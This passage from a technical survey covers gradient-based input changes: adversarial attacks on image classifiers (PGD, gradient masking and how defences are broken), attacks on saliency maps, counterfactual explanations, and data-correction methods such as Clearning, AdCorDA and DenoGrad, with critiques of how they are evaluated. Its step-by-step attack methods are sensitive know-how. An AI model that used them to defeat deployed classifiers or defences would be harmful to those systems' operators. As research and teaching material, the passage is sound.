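Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, for a given average weight. But the average weight usually falls as n rises. Programmers set a network's initial weights at random, with a typical size of about 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, so that its output stays at a similar scale. The sign step then changes the output by ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n. With ε = 1/255, a single unit gives these figures:

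| Image size | Inputs | Typical weight | Change from random signs | Change from the sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.004 | 1.52 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 6.96 |

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended this argument from one unit to deep networks. They prove that at initialisation the 1-norm of the loss gradient grows like √n. The same rate holds for attacks under other norms if the budget grows with n so that the typical change per pixel stays the same. The proof makes these assumptions:

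- The units form layers and use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Each ReLU lets half of its inputs through, independently of the weights.
- The weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of connections entering the unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights entering the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every input reaches the output through the same collection of path types, as measured by the number of connections entering each unit on the way.

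Under these conditions the size of the weights exactly offsets the number of paths through the network, so the result barely depends on the architecture. Convolutional networks satisfy the last condition except near the edges of the image. The theorem does not cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections break the assumption about variance.

Training also breaks the assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. The gradient's 1-norm still grew in proportion to √n, and so did the vulnerability, while accuracy on unmodified images stayed the same. Strong enough adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed inputs, removed this dependence on dimension. Copying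 pixels adds inputs without adding information, so the experiment isolates the effect of dimension well, but a better camera would also capture more detail. The researchers found much the same growth in a second test, using shrunken versions of real high-resolution photographs.

As training went on, the average size of the gradients fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Someone who measures a model's sensitivity on its training data will therefore tend to underestimate it.

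### Projected gradient descent

A single step relies on the gradient at the original input, which may point the wrong way a short distance later. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes it. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the recorded input.
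2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget. For a max-norm limit, this means clipping each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾))), where Π is the projection. Under a Euclidean limit, step 3 moves along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer than ε. The method is called descent because it descends the negative loss, which raises the loss itself.

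A small example shows the benefit. Suppose that a perturbation (d₁, d₂) changes the loss by d₁ − 0.1d₂ + 2d₁d₂, and that neither value may exceed 1 in size. The gradient at the start is (1, −0.1), so the sign method jumps to (1, −1). The linear expansion predicts a rise of 1.1, but the loss actually falls by 0.9. PGD with α = 0.25, starting from the recorded input, recovers from its first step:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Perturbation after it | Change in loss |
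|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.1) | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.9) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.1 |
| 4 | (1.5, 1.4) | (1, 0.5) | 1.95 |
| 5 | (2, 1.9) | (1, 0.75) | 2.43 |
| 6 | (2.5, 1.9) | (1, 1) | 2.9 |

In steps 5 and 6, the projection holds d₁ at 1. The final value, 2.9, is the highest within the budget. But a run starting at (−0.5, −0.8) ends at (−1, −1), where the loss has risen by only 1.1 and every permitted move lowers it. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several random starting points and keep the best result.

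Large networks have many such local maxima. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly equal, even though the maxima lay far apart. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence is good for the networks they tested, but it can't rule out rare maxima that gradient methods don't reach.

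How much the extra steps help depends on the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient predicted vulnerability closely with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Mądry and colleagues used about 3% on CIFAR-10 and found that larger perturbations aligned less with the original gradient, with some pointing against it. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified images, 56.1% of images after the sign step, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

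### Gradient masking

A failed attack can mean that the model is robust or that its gradient is useless to the attacker. In the second case, known as gradient masking, inputs that fool the model still exist within the budget, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them.

Multiplying a classifier's logits by 100 can make a gradient-sign attack fail. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 2. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 0.12, and the loss has an ordinary gradient. After the multiplication, the lead is 200 and the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed loss gradient is zero and the sign step leaves the image unchanged. Yet the scaled classifier makes the same decision as the original for every image. Its logit gradients are 100 times as large, so a saliency map drawn from them would keep the same pattern.

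Regression and forecasting models can have a similar problem even without a defence, because the gradient of a squared error is zero wherever the model fits its target exactly. An attacker can instead follow the gradient of the model's output, or start PGD from a random point.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can mask gradients by design. It may include an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels. It may process the input at random, so the gradient from one run may not match the gradient from the next. Or it may pass the input through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

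"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" develops an attack for each of three kinds of defence that obstruct gradients. For defences that use rounding or similar operations, the attacker runs the real operation in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If a defence cleans an image without changing it much, the approximation can be the identity function, which treats the cleaning as if it did nothing. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. For defences with long chains of computation, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables whose gradients don't vanish or explode.

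Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

Several results can reveal masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
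- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no effective limit fails to bring the accuracy to zero.

The last sign is strong because an attacker who can change each pixel by half its range can turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a recent case in image classifiers for voting, where a network kept 16% accuracy under one iterative attack that could change every pixel by its full range. The paper attributes this to masking under the usual classification loss.

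The standard remedy is to include an attack that uses only the model's outputs. Such attacks are slower because they must search without a gradient to guide them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines this trade-off for attacks that alter only a few pixels but may change those pixels completely. The first-order prediction can fail over such large changes even when the gradient is correct. A random search that keeps only changes that help is immune to masking, but with 50 pixels on ImageNet it fell behind a gradient attack on three of five models, by 9.8 percentage points on one. The paper attributes the weakness of gradient attacks to accepting changes because the gradient predicts they will help, and its own attack checks each proposed change against the loss.

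### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The measured value is an upper limit on the true value, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested attacks failed.

The choice of attack can affect measured robustness as much as the choice of model. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 51.31% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes PGD with automatic step sizes and a search that needs no gradient. The loss that the attack maximises also affects the result. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Raising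 the usual classification loss left 48.12% accuracy. Trying several wrong classes in turn, with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits, left 42.70% but took almost six times as long. They came within 0.2 points of that result in the shorter time by using the usual loss for the first phase and the loss unaffected by rescaling afterwards.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack and excludes defences that only disable gradient attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the following figures for the most robust model in each category:

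| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, max norm | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, max norm | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, max norm | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under changes of at most 3% of the pixel range. The list covers only models that researchers have submitted, the newest from 2024, so better results may now be possible. The order at the top is also uncertain. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists different models first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, probably because it used another version of the ranking.

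All four leading models use MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a network's internal features after training. This could mask gradients, so *MeanSparse* (2024) tests it with an attack that avoids disturbing the affected features. On a small network, this attack was stronger than 50 steps of PGD, but MeanSparse still improved robustness. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also tested a MeanSparse network for CIFAR-100 with almost the same ordinary accuracy as the leader. Their strongest combination of attacks left it with 44.31% accuracy, less than half a point below the leaderboard figure. Masking therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the result, at least against attacks of this kind.

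### Changing the explanation and keeping the prediction

An attacker can also change the saliency map without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, search for the perturbation that changes the map most while keeping the predicted class the same and changing no pixel by more than ε.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three attacks, each with a different measure of change in the map. One lowers the scores of the k pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the scores in a region that the attacker chooses. Each attack takes up to 300 signed steps, like those of PGD, and returns the most altered map among the steps that kept the prediction. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, perturbations that people could hardly see greatly changed the maps from plain gradients,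 integrated gradients and the related method DeepLIFT. Completeness does not protect integrated gradients, because it fixes the total of the scores when the output stays the same but not how they are distributed among the pixels.

These attacks depend on curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For a smooth function, a small perturbation d has these effects:

change in output ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

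change in gradient ≈ Hd

Here g is the gradient of the output, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker can choose d so that g·d is zero. The output then changes only in proportion to the square of the perturbation's size, while the gradient changes in proportion to the size itself.

For example, let f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 50x₂². At (1, 0) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 2), so a saliency map ranks x₂ first. Lowering x₁ by 0.02 and raising x₂ by 0.02 leaves the output at 1, but the second derivative of −100 in x₂ reduces the second gradient entry by 100 × 0.02 = 2. The gradient is now (1, 0), so the map gives x₂ no importance. A linear model has no curvature, so this attack cannot change its plain gradient map.

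ReLU networks complicate the calculation because they are piecewise linear. Within each piece the second derivative is zero, so it gives the attacker no direction, and the gradient jumps at the borders between pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues computed the attack on a copy of the network in which a smooth curve of similar shape replaced each ReLU. The resulting images also changed the original network's saliency maps. Zero second derivatives therefore don't protect the explanation if many borders lie nearby. They hide the direction an attacker needs to change the explanation, much as rounding hides the direction needed to change the prediction.

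Both maps in the small example are correct, since the model's sensitivity to x₂ did vanish. But a map for one input may not hold for another that looks the same. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map of a tissue image to choose where to take a biopsy. They add that measurement biases, as well as attackers, might produce such perturbations. Their experiments searched for the worst case, so they don't establish how often ordinary measurement errors would have this effect.

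### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result, such as the extra income with which an applicant would have received a loan. Wachter and colleagues (2017) proposed finding it by minimising

r(x, x′) + λ·ℓ(f(x′), y′),

where x is the recorded input, x′ is the changed one, y′ is the desired output, r measures distance, ℓ is the loss measured against y′, and λ sets the balance between the two. An attack that aims for a particular wrong answer minimises the same loss with a fixed limit on the distance. The counterfactual method adds the distance as a penalty instead.

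For a linear model the two give steps in the same direction. With half the squared Euclidean distance for r and half the squared error for ℓ, the minimum is at

d = −λ(f(x) − y′)g/(1 + λ‖g‖²).

As λ grows, this approaches the DeepFool step, which reaches the desired output exactly. In the earlier linear example, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, the output is 2 and the desired output is 1. Setting λ = 1 lowers the output to 1.16, and setting λ = 10 lowers it to 1.02.

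*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate over whether adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ at all, citing Browne and Swift (2020), Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) and Freiesleben (2022), among others. Wachter and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples are a kind of counterfactual, but suggested two differences. Attacks usually measure distance in a way that favors tiny changes spread over many input features, and they may produce examples that could never occur in the real world.

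The choice of distance matters. In the same example, the 1-norm changes only x₁, which a loan applicant could understand and perhaps act on, whereas the max norm changes all three inputs. But a change to a single input can also be an attack, as the attacks on a few pixels show. The second difference is even weaker, because researchers have produced adversarial examples that resemble real data. Browne and Swift conclude that neither difference is enough, and that the important question is whether the change affects features that are meaningful to people.

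Zaher and colleagues accept the objection about realistic inputs but argue that a better distance can still separate the two. They measure distance by how much a change alters the internal features of an adversarially trained image model, since such features correspond more closely to what people see. Their method uses an image generator to build a gradual path from the original picture to an example of the desired class, then shortens the path while keeping the last image in that class. On three image datasets, they report more meaningful changes than earlier methods produced. The method needs a generator and an adversarially trained model for the same kind of image, and what counts as a meaningful change depends on that model's features.

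The definitions also differ in whether the model has to be wrong. Athalye and colleagues define an adversarial image as one that is close to the original but is not assigned the original's true class. A counterfactual only has to produce the desired output, which may be correct. For example, a model is probably right to predict a lower price for a house when 20 square metres are removed, but it is wrong to classify a cat as a dog after an invisible change to the image. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the correct output for the changed input, which can't be determined from the gradient or the distance between the inputs.

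## Lowering the loss: correcting recorded data

Correcting an input by lowering the loss assumes that the recorded target is right, or nearly right, and that the error is in the input. Statisticians have for decades used errors-in-variables models, which make such assumptions explicit.

### The errors-in-variables objective

Ordinary regression attributes all of the noise to the target. An errors-in-variables model also allows for noise in the recorded inputs:

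x = z + input noise

y = f(z) + target noise

Here z is the true input, which nobody observes. Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every input and in the target, and that no value of z is more likely than another beforehand. The most likely true input is then the one that minimises

E(z) = ½(f(z) − y)² + ½‖z − x‖².

The first term penalises misfit to the target, and the second penalises distance from the recorded input. Without the second term, every input that produces the target would be equally good.

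This is the counterfactual objective from the previous section with λ = 1, so it gives the same result for the linear example, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ with recorded input (1, 1, 2) and target 1. The corrected input is (0.68, 1.16, 1.92), for which f(x) = 1.16. The remaining error of 0.16 is the model's estimate of the noise in the target. The interpretation differs because the correction estimates the case that actually occurred, whereas a counterfactual describes a different case.

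### Clearning

Clearning, which Weigend, Zimmermann and Neuneier introduced in 1995, minimises this objective by gradient descent. Let Δ = z − x be the correction to one record, and let g be the gradient of the output at the corrected input. The derivative of E with respect to z is (f(z) − y)g + Δ. Subtracting η times this derivative from the current correction gives the Clearning update:

Δ ← (1 − η)Δ − η(f(x + Δ) − y)g.

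The last part is the usual step down the loss. The factor 1 − η shrinks the correction slightly at each step, which pulls the input back toward its recorded value. The two effects balance when Δ = −(f(x + Δ) − y)g. With η = 0.1, the error in the example falls from 1 to 0.475, 0.278 and 0.204 in the first three steps and then approaches 0.16, whereas it would approach zero without the pull toward the recorded value.

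The full method also trains the network. The program stores a correction for every training record, starting from zero, and processes each record as follows:

1. Add the stored correction to the recorded input and run the network.
2. Backpropagate the error to the weights and the inputs.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient, and the correction with the formula above.

Zimmermann and Neuneier found that the same learning rate works well for both updates. They note that accepting a small error in the inputs can greatly reduce the error in the target, especially for outliers.

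Changing the weights could also remove the misfit. In the example, the shortest such change is −(1, 1, 2)/6, which gives the weights (1.83, −1.17, 0.17) and an output of exactly 1. One record is not enough to tell whether a weight or an input is wrong. With many records, the same weights must fit all of them, while each correction applies to only one. Training therefore tends to fit patterns shared by many records by changing the weights, and isolated deviations by correcting the inputs. But the network also learns from inputs that the method has already moved toward the network's predictions, so an early mistake can reinforce itself.

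### The German bond experiment

In their 1997 paper, Zimmermann and Neuneier tested an extended version of the method on six-month forecasts of the German bond rate. They prepared 39 inputs from 16 financial time series and trained a network with 20 hidden units on data from April 1974 to December 1991. A simple trading rule bought the bond when the forecast return was positive and sold it otherwise. The results for January 1992 to May 1996 were as follows:

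| Measure | Standard training | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with the correct sign | 66% | 81% |
| Share of the maximum possible return | 44% | 75% |
| Annual return | 4.5% | 8.5% |

On the training period, the two networks predicted the sign correctly 93% and 96% of the time. The large difference therefore appeared only on new data, as expected if the combined method reduced overfitting.

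The experiment cannot show how much cleaning contributed. The combined method also added random noise to the cleaned inputs and relied on noise in the weight updates to find a more stable solution, and the paper doesn't test these parts separately. The evidence is also limited because the 53-month test period contains fewer than nine separate six-month periods. The wider project covered three financial markets in each of seven countries, but the paper reports only this market.

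Zimmermann and Neuneier acknowledge that there is no easy way to clean the test data, which they call a "serious disadvantage" of cleaning. The correction depends on the target, which a forecaster doesn't yet know. A network trained on cleaned inputs must therefore forecast from uncleaned ones.

The added noise was meant to solve this problem. During training, the program subtracts a randomly chosen record's correction from the cleaned input for the current record. If both come from the same record, the result is the original recorded input. The network therefore trains on inputs with the kind of noise the corrections have found, including any lopsided errors or errors that affect several inputs together. It learns to tolerate this noise, so it doesn't need clean inputs to make forecasts.

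### Weighting the correction by the noise

Equal noise in every input is rarely realistic. Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier, in *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data*, had already proposed a more general objective in 1993. With σⱼ² as the variance of the noise in input j, σ_y² as the variance of the noise in the target and p(z) as the probability density of the true inputs, it is

½(f(z) − y)²/σ_y² + ½ Σⱼ(zⱼ − xⱼ)²/σⱼ² − log p(z).

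Dividing by the variance penalises changes to noisy inputs less than changes to precise ones. The density term favours common kinds of input. Its gradient, which diffusion denoisers learn from data, can correct an input without a target.

Leaving out the density term, the minimum for a linear model is easy to find. Let C be the covariance matrix of the input noise, which has the variances on its diagonal. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the correction must point along −Cg if the error is positive. Solving for its length gives

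d = −(f(x) − y)Cg/(σ_y² + gᵀCg).

The formula also covers errors that tend to occur together, such as those of two sensors that share a faulty power supply. Nonzero entries off the diagonal of C represent how such errors are related.

In the example, suppose that x₃ is the only noisy value. Multiplying the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) by C then leaves only its third entry, and the correction is (0, 0, −2). This recovers the true input, (1, 1, 0), which the Euclidean step missed by 1.95. The variance of x₃ cancels out, so it is enough to know that the other values are exact. Other assumptions about the noise give different corrections to the same record:

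| Assumed noise | Correction | New output | Distance from the true input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all inputs, none in the target | (−0.381, 0.190, −0.095) | 1 | 1.95 |
| Equal in all inputs and the target | (−0.32, 0.16, −0.08) | 1.16 | 1.95 |
| Only in x₁ | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.06 |
| Only in x₃ | (0, 0, −2) | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 2 in x₃ and 1 in the target | (0, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 |
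| Only in the target | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Suppose instead that all three inputs were right and the target should have been 2, so any change to the inputs adds error. The Euclidean step moves the record 0.44 away from the truth, and the step that was exactly right before moves it 2 away. A specific assumption about the noise, which helps most when it is right, can do the most harm when it is wrong. The loss is zero after either step, so it can't be used to detect the error.

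The variances must therefore come from another source, such as calibration records or repeated measurements. Tresp and colleagues let them differ from record to record, so a value recorded while a sensor was failing can have a larger variance than usual. An infinite variance means the recorded value carries no information, which makes a missing value a special case of a noisy one.

Learning the variances from the same data is difficult. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, found that the estimated input noise often shrank to zero during training. They explain that the likelihood can become infinite when the model treats every recorded input as exact. They therefore fix the ratio of input noise to target noise, known as the Deming factor, and learn only the target noise. For a linear model with equal noise in all inputs and a Deming factor of δ, the correction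 is

d = −δ²(f(x) − y)g/(1 + δ²‖g‖²).

With δ = 0 the inputs don't change, δ = 1 gives the result of Clearning, and a very large δ gives the shortest correction that removes the whole misfit. Martin and Elster suggest that δ = 1 may be reasonable when the data have been normalised and both inputs and targets are noisy, but say that estimating the best value would require a separate study.

Both papers also describe a more cautious approach, which averages over the possible true inputs instead of choosing one. Tresp and colleagues tested this on house prices, using 28 complete records and 225 with one of the two inputs missing. Averaging over the missing input's possible values gave better predictions than using the complete records alone, but filling each gap with the mean gave worse ones. They explain that a filled-in value can produce a large misfit, which gives the record a strong influence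 on the weights even though the value is very unlikely to be right.

### AdCorDA and misclassified images

For an image classifier, the target is a class label. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *AdCorDA*, used adversarial attacks to repair training images that a network had misclassified. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network and separate the training images that it classifies correctly from those that it gets wrong.
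2. Attack each misclassified image with its recorded label as the desired answer. Keep the perturbed image only if the network now gives that label.
3. Combine the perturbed images with the correctly classified ones. The network is 100% accurate on this new set.
4. Train the network further so that it adapts from the new set back to the original one. An extra penalty encourages its final-layer outputs to vary together in the same way on both sets.

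One of the attacks in step 2 moves each pixel against the sign of the loss gradient, as in PGD with the direction reversed. Five iterations of this attack repaired 2,490 of the 2,538 CIFAR-100 images that a ResNet-34 had misclassified. Another attack, which searches for a small Euclidean change, repaired all 2,538.

Shen and colleagues also ran a version that simply removed the misclassified images from the new set. A comparison of test accuracy shows that this produced most of the improvement:

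| Network and dataset | Misclassified, out of 45,000 | Original accuracy | After removal | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 2,538 | 78.41% | 82.98% | 83.64% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 775 | 79.74% | 83.89% | 83.25% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 80 | 94.22% | 96.40% | 96.71% |

For the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, removal accounted for 4.57 of the 5.23 points gained. For the ResNet-50, removal did better than every correction. The best correction for that model added random black and white pixels without using a gradient, and repaired only 45 of the 775 images.

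Much of the gain may come from extra training rather than from removing images. On CIFAR-10, leaving out 80 of 45,000 images seems unlikely to add more than two points. In step 4, the network also made up to 20 more passes through the data, with much smaller batches and the added penalty. The paper doesn't report results for a network given the same extra training on unchanged data.

The method also treats a wrong answer as a fault in the image. In one example, the network misclassified a horse as a car. Shen and colleagues used a gradient-based map to show that it had relied mainly on the surroundings, and the attack corrected the answer by changing them. But the photograph contained no measurement error; the perturbation adapted it to the network's faulty reliance on context. If the label had been wrong instead, the same procedure would have changed a good image to fit the wrong label.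 Lowering the loss does not always make data better for training either, a fact used deliberately to create unlearnable examples.

### How DenoGrad works

*Kernel Corrector LSTM* (2024) describes several forecasting methods that continue the idea behind Clearning, including PastProp (2021), which divides the training error between the weights and the data. In November 2025, Alonso-Ramos and colleagues introduced DenoGrad, which separates training from data correction. A deep network first learns from the noisy data, and its gradients then correct those data while its weights stay fixed. The cleaner data are intended for simpler models that people can interpret, such as linear regression and small decision trees.

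Alonso-Ramos and colleagues argue that no definition of noise suits every task, so they define it by disagreement with a well-fitted model. For tables, the method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the noisy records and freeze its weights.
2. Compare each prediction with its recorded target. Leave the record alone if the error is below a chosen threshold.
3. For the other records, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the inputs and the target.
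4. Join the two gradients into one vector, divide it by its length, and subtract a small multiple of the result from the inputs and the target.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every error is below the threshold or the program reaches a maximum number of passes.

The threshold leaves some noise in the data to reduce the risk of overfitting. Target correction is optional in the software that Alonso-Ramos and colleagues released, and they recommend it for tables. Their example code uses a step of 0.05, a threshold of 0.01 and at most 200 passes.

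In the linear example, the joined gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, −1), where the last entry belongs to the target. Its length is 2.5, so each step of 0.05 reduces the error by 0.125, and eight steps remove it. The inputs become (0.68, 1.16, 1.92), the same as with Clearning, and the target becomes 1.16. For a linear model, both methods find the shortest combined change to inputs and target that removes the misfit, but Clearning leaves the remaining 0.16 as unexplained error, while DenoGrad adds it to the target.

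For nonlinear models, the two methods can differ more, because DenoGrad has no term that pulls a record back toward its original values. Only the threshold and the limit on passes restrict how far it moves a record. The fixed step length can also cause small oscillations. If the initial error in the example had been 1.05, the error would eventually alternate between 0.05 and −0.075, both outside the threshold, until the program reached the limit on passes.

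Normalising the gradients together also determines how far the target moves towards the original prediction. For a linear model, it moves 1/(1 + ‖g‖²) of the way, which is 16% in the example. The example's weights are unusually large for rescaled data, though. If the inputs are uncorrelated and every variable, including the target, has a spread of 1, then ‖g‖² equals the share of the target's variation that the model explains. This share cannot exceed 1, so the target moves at least half of the way. If the model explains 80% of the variation, the target moves 56% of the way. Correlated inputs can have larger gradients, and the target then moves less.

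Time series need a different procedure because each measurement appears in several training examples. A model that predicts the next hour from the previous 24 uses each measurement as an input in up to 24 overlapping windows and as a target in another. Each window gives a different gradient for that measurement. In the first version of the method, the program subtracts a small multiple of each window's normalised gradient from the data, skipping windows whose error is below the threshold. It reads the new targets from the corrected series instead of correcting them separately. Recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, need more passes because their gradients weaken as they pass back through the time steps.

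### Testing on corrected data

A 2026 revision of the DenoGrad paper evaluates the method on ten datasets and reports an average gain of 49.17% when DenoGrad changed both inputs and targets, and 14.41% when it changed only the inputs. These figures come from models tested on data that DenoGrad had also corrected. On ECL, a dataset of electricity use, the error was 0.045 after correction and 0.995 on clean data, a 22-fold difference that removing noise would not explain.

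One possible explanation is that the correction moves the test targets toward the predictions. If every target moves 29% of the way to its prediction, the squared error halves without the model learning anything. Moving the targets by 56%, as in the calculation above, would cut it by about 80%. The two averages fit this explanation, since about 35 of the 49 points disappear when the targets stay fixed. Some of those 35 points could still reflect real improvement, because noisy targets do need correction, but the test cannot distinguish targets that became more accurate from targets that only moved closer to the predictions.

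For ECL, Alonso-Ramos and colleagues report a correlation of 1.0000 between the corrected targets and the originals. This suggests that the correction preserved the targets' pattern, but correlation ignores changes of scale. If a model always predicted the mean and each target moved 79% of the way toward it, the squared error would fall from 0.995 to about 0.045, and the correlation would still be exactly 1. The reported correlation cannot rule out such shrinkage, although it doesn't show that any occurred.

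Corrected inputs can also carry information about the target. Suppose two houses have the same recorded input, (1, 1, 2), but different targets, 1 and 3. No model can predict both correctly from these records. Correcting only the inputs changes the first to (0.619, 1.190, 1.905) and the second to (1.381, 0.810, 2.095). The linear model now predicts 1 and 3 exactly, because each correction used that house's target. This would happen even if the prices differed only by chance.

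Such leakage would explain another result in the revision. On House Prices and on Support2, a dataset of hospital patients, correcting only the inputs gave a lower error than clean data, although the targets were unchanged. Smoothed data may sometimes be easier to fit with simple models, which could account for a small advantage. But the corrected inputs contain information from the targets that the clean inputs lack, so a lower error is not evidence that the corrected inputs are closer to the true values.

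"Kernel Corrector LSTM" avoids the problem by always testing on the original data, and warns that correcting the test data would probably make the results look too good. Its method finds suspicious values from a network's internal states instead of the input gradient. Of 199 monthly series, it forecast 102 significantly better than an ordinary network did and 50 worse. However, its average error was higher (4.64 versus 3.48) because its failures were more severe. In one case it altered a series that had no outliers, and the forecasts became much worse.

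The first version of the DenoGrad paper includes a similar test, in which models learn from corrected data and then predict uncorrected data. It measures performance with R², the share of the target's variation that a model explains. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. These are some of the results:

| Dataset and model | R² after training on recorded data | R² after training on corrected data |
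|---|---|---|
| House Prices, linear (ridge) regression | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| House Prices, support vector regression | 0.507 | 0.554 |
| Support2, decision tree | 0.368 | 0.306 |
| ECL, linear (ridge) regression | 0.744 | 0.847 |
| ECL, decision tree | 0.790 | 0.839 |
| Weather (WTH), linear (ridge) regression | 0.455 | 0.389 |

On the five real tables, training on the recorded data produced an R² above zero for 20 combinations of dataset and model. DenoGrad improved 11 of these and worsened 9, with a median change of about 0.001. The test may understate the benefit, because the recorded test data are also noisy and some tables may have had little noise to remove. Even so, the results offer little support for a large general improvement on tables.

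The gains on ECL are larger, and leakage cannot explain them because the test data were unchanged. But a simple moving average over five measurements did slightly better, reaching 0.880 with linear regression and 0.849 with the decision tree. Smoothing the series may therefore have been enough to produce these gains.

Alonso-Ramos and colleagues also checked whether each method preserved the distribution of the data and the correlations between variables. DenoGrad did well on both, which is evidence against severe distortion. But the method that preserved the data best, a network designed to subtract noise, had barely changed them, and the researchers concluded that it was not really denoising. In their time-series tests, two simpler smoothing methods gave the best predictions on most corrected test sets, but the researchers suggested that these methods may have done so by distorting the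 data. The same concern applies to DenoGrad's own scores on corrected test data.

A more direct test would add known errors to clean data and measure how close each corrected value comes to the true one.

### Systematic errors

Alonso-Ramos and colleagues designed DenoGrad for random noise that averages to zero. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the network can learn the underlying pattern. It may learn systematic errors as part of that pattern, because they do not cancel.

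Suppose the third sensor in the example always reads 2 units too high. The network can compensate by subtracting 1 from every output, since the weight of x₃ is 0.5. It then fits every target exactly, so the loss gradient is zero and DenoGrad makes no correction, even though every record is wrong.

Now suppose the fault affects a random half of the records, and the network cannot distinguish them from the others. If its weights stay the same, the best compromise is to subtract 0.5 from every output. The outputs are then 0.5 too high for the faulty records and 0.5 too low for the sound ones. Because these errors are equal in size, DenoGrad changes both groups by the same amount, lowering x₃ slightly in the faulty records and raising it in the sound ones. It also changes x₁ and x₂, which were correct in every record.

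## The gradient of the data density as a denoiser

The density gradient, or score, is the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the data at the input x. It points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. Unlike the loss gradient, it doesn't depend on a target or a predictive model. Under certain assumptions about the noise, a step along the density gradient gives the best estimate of the clean value.

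### Tweedie's formula

Suppose that each recorded value x is a clean value z plus independent noise, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and known variance σ². Tweedie's formula gives the average of all the clean values that could have produced x, weighted by their probability:

E[z | x] = x + σ²∇log p(x).

Here p is the density of the recorded values, including their noise. No other estimate has a smaller expected squared error.

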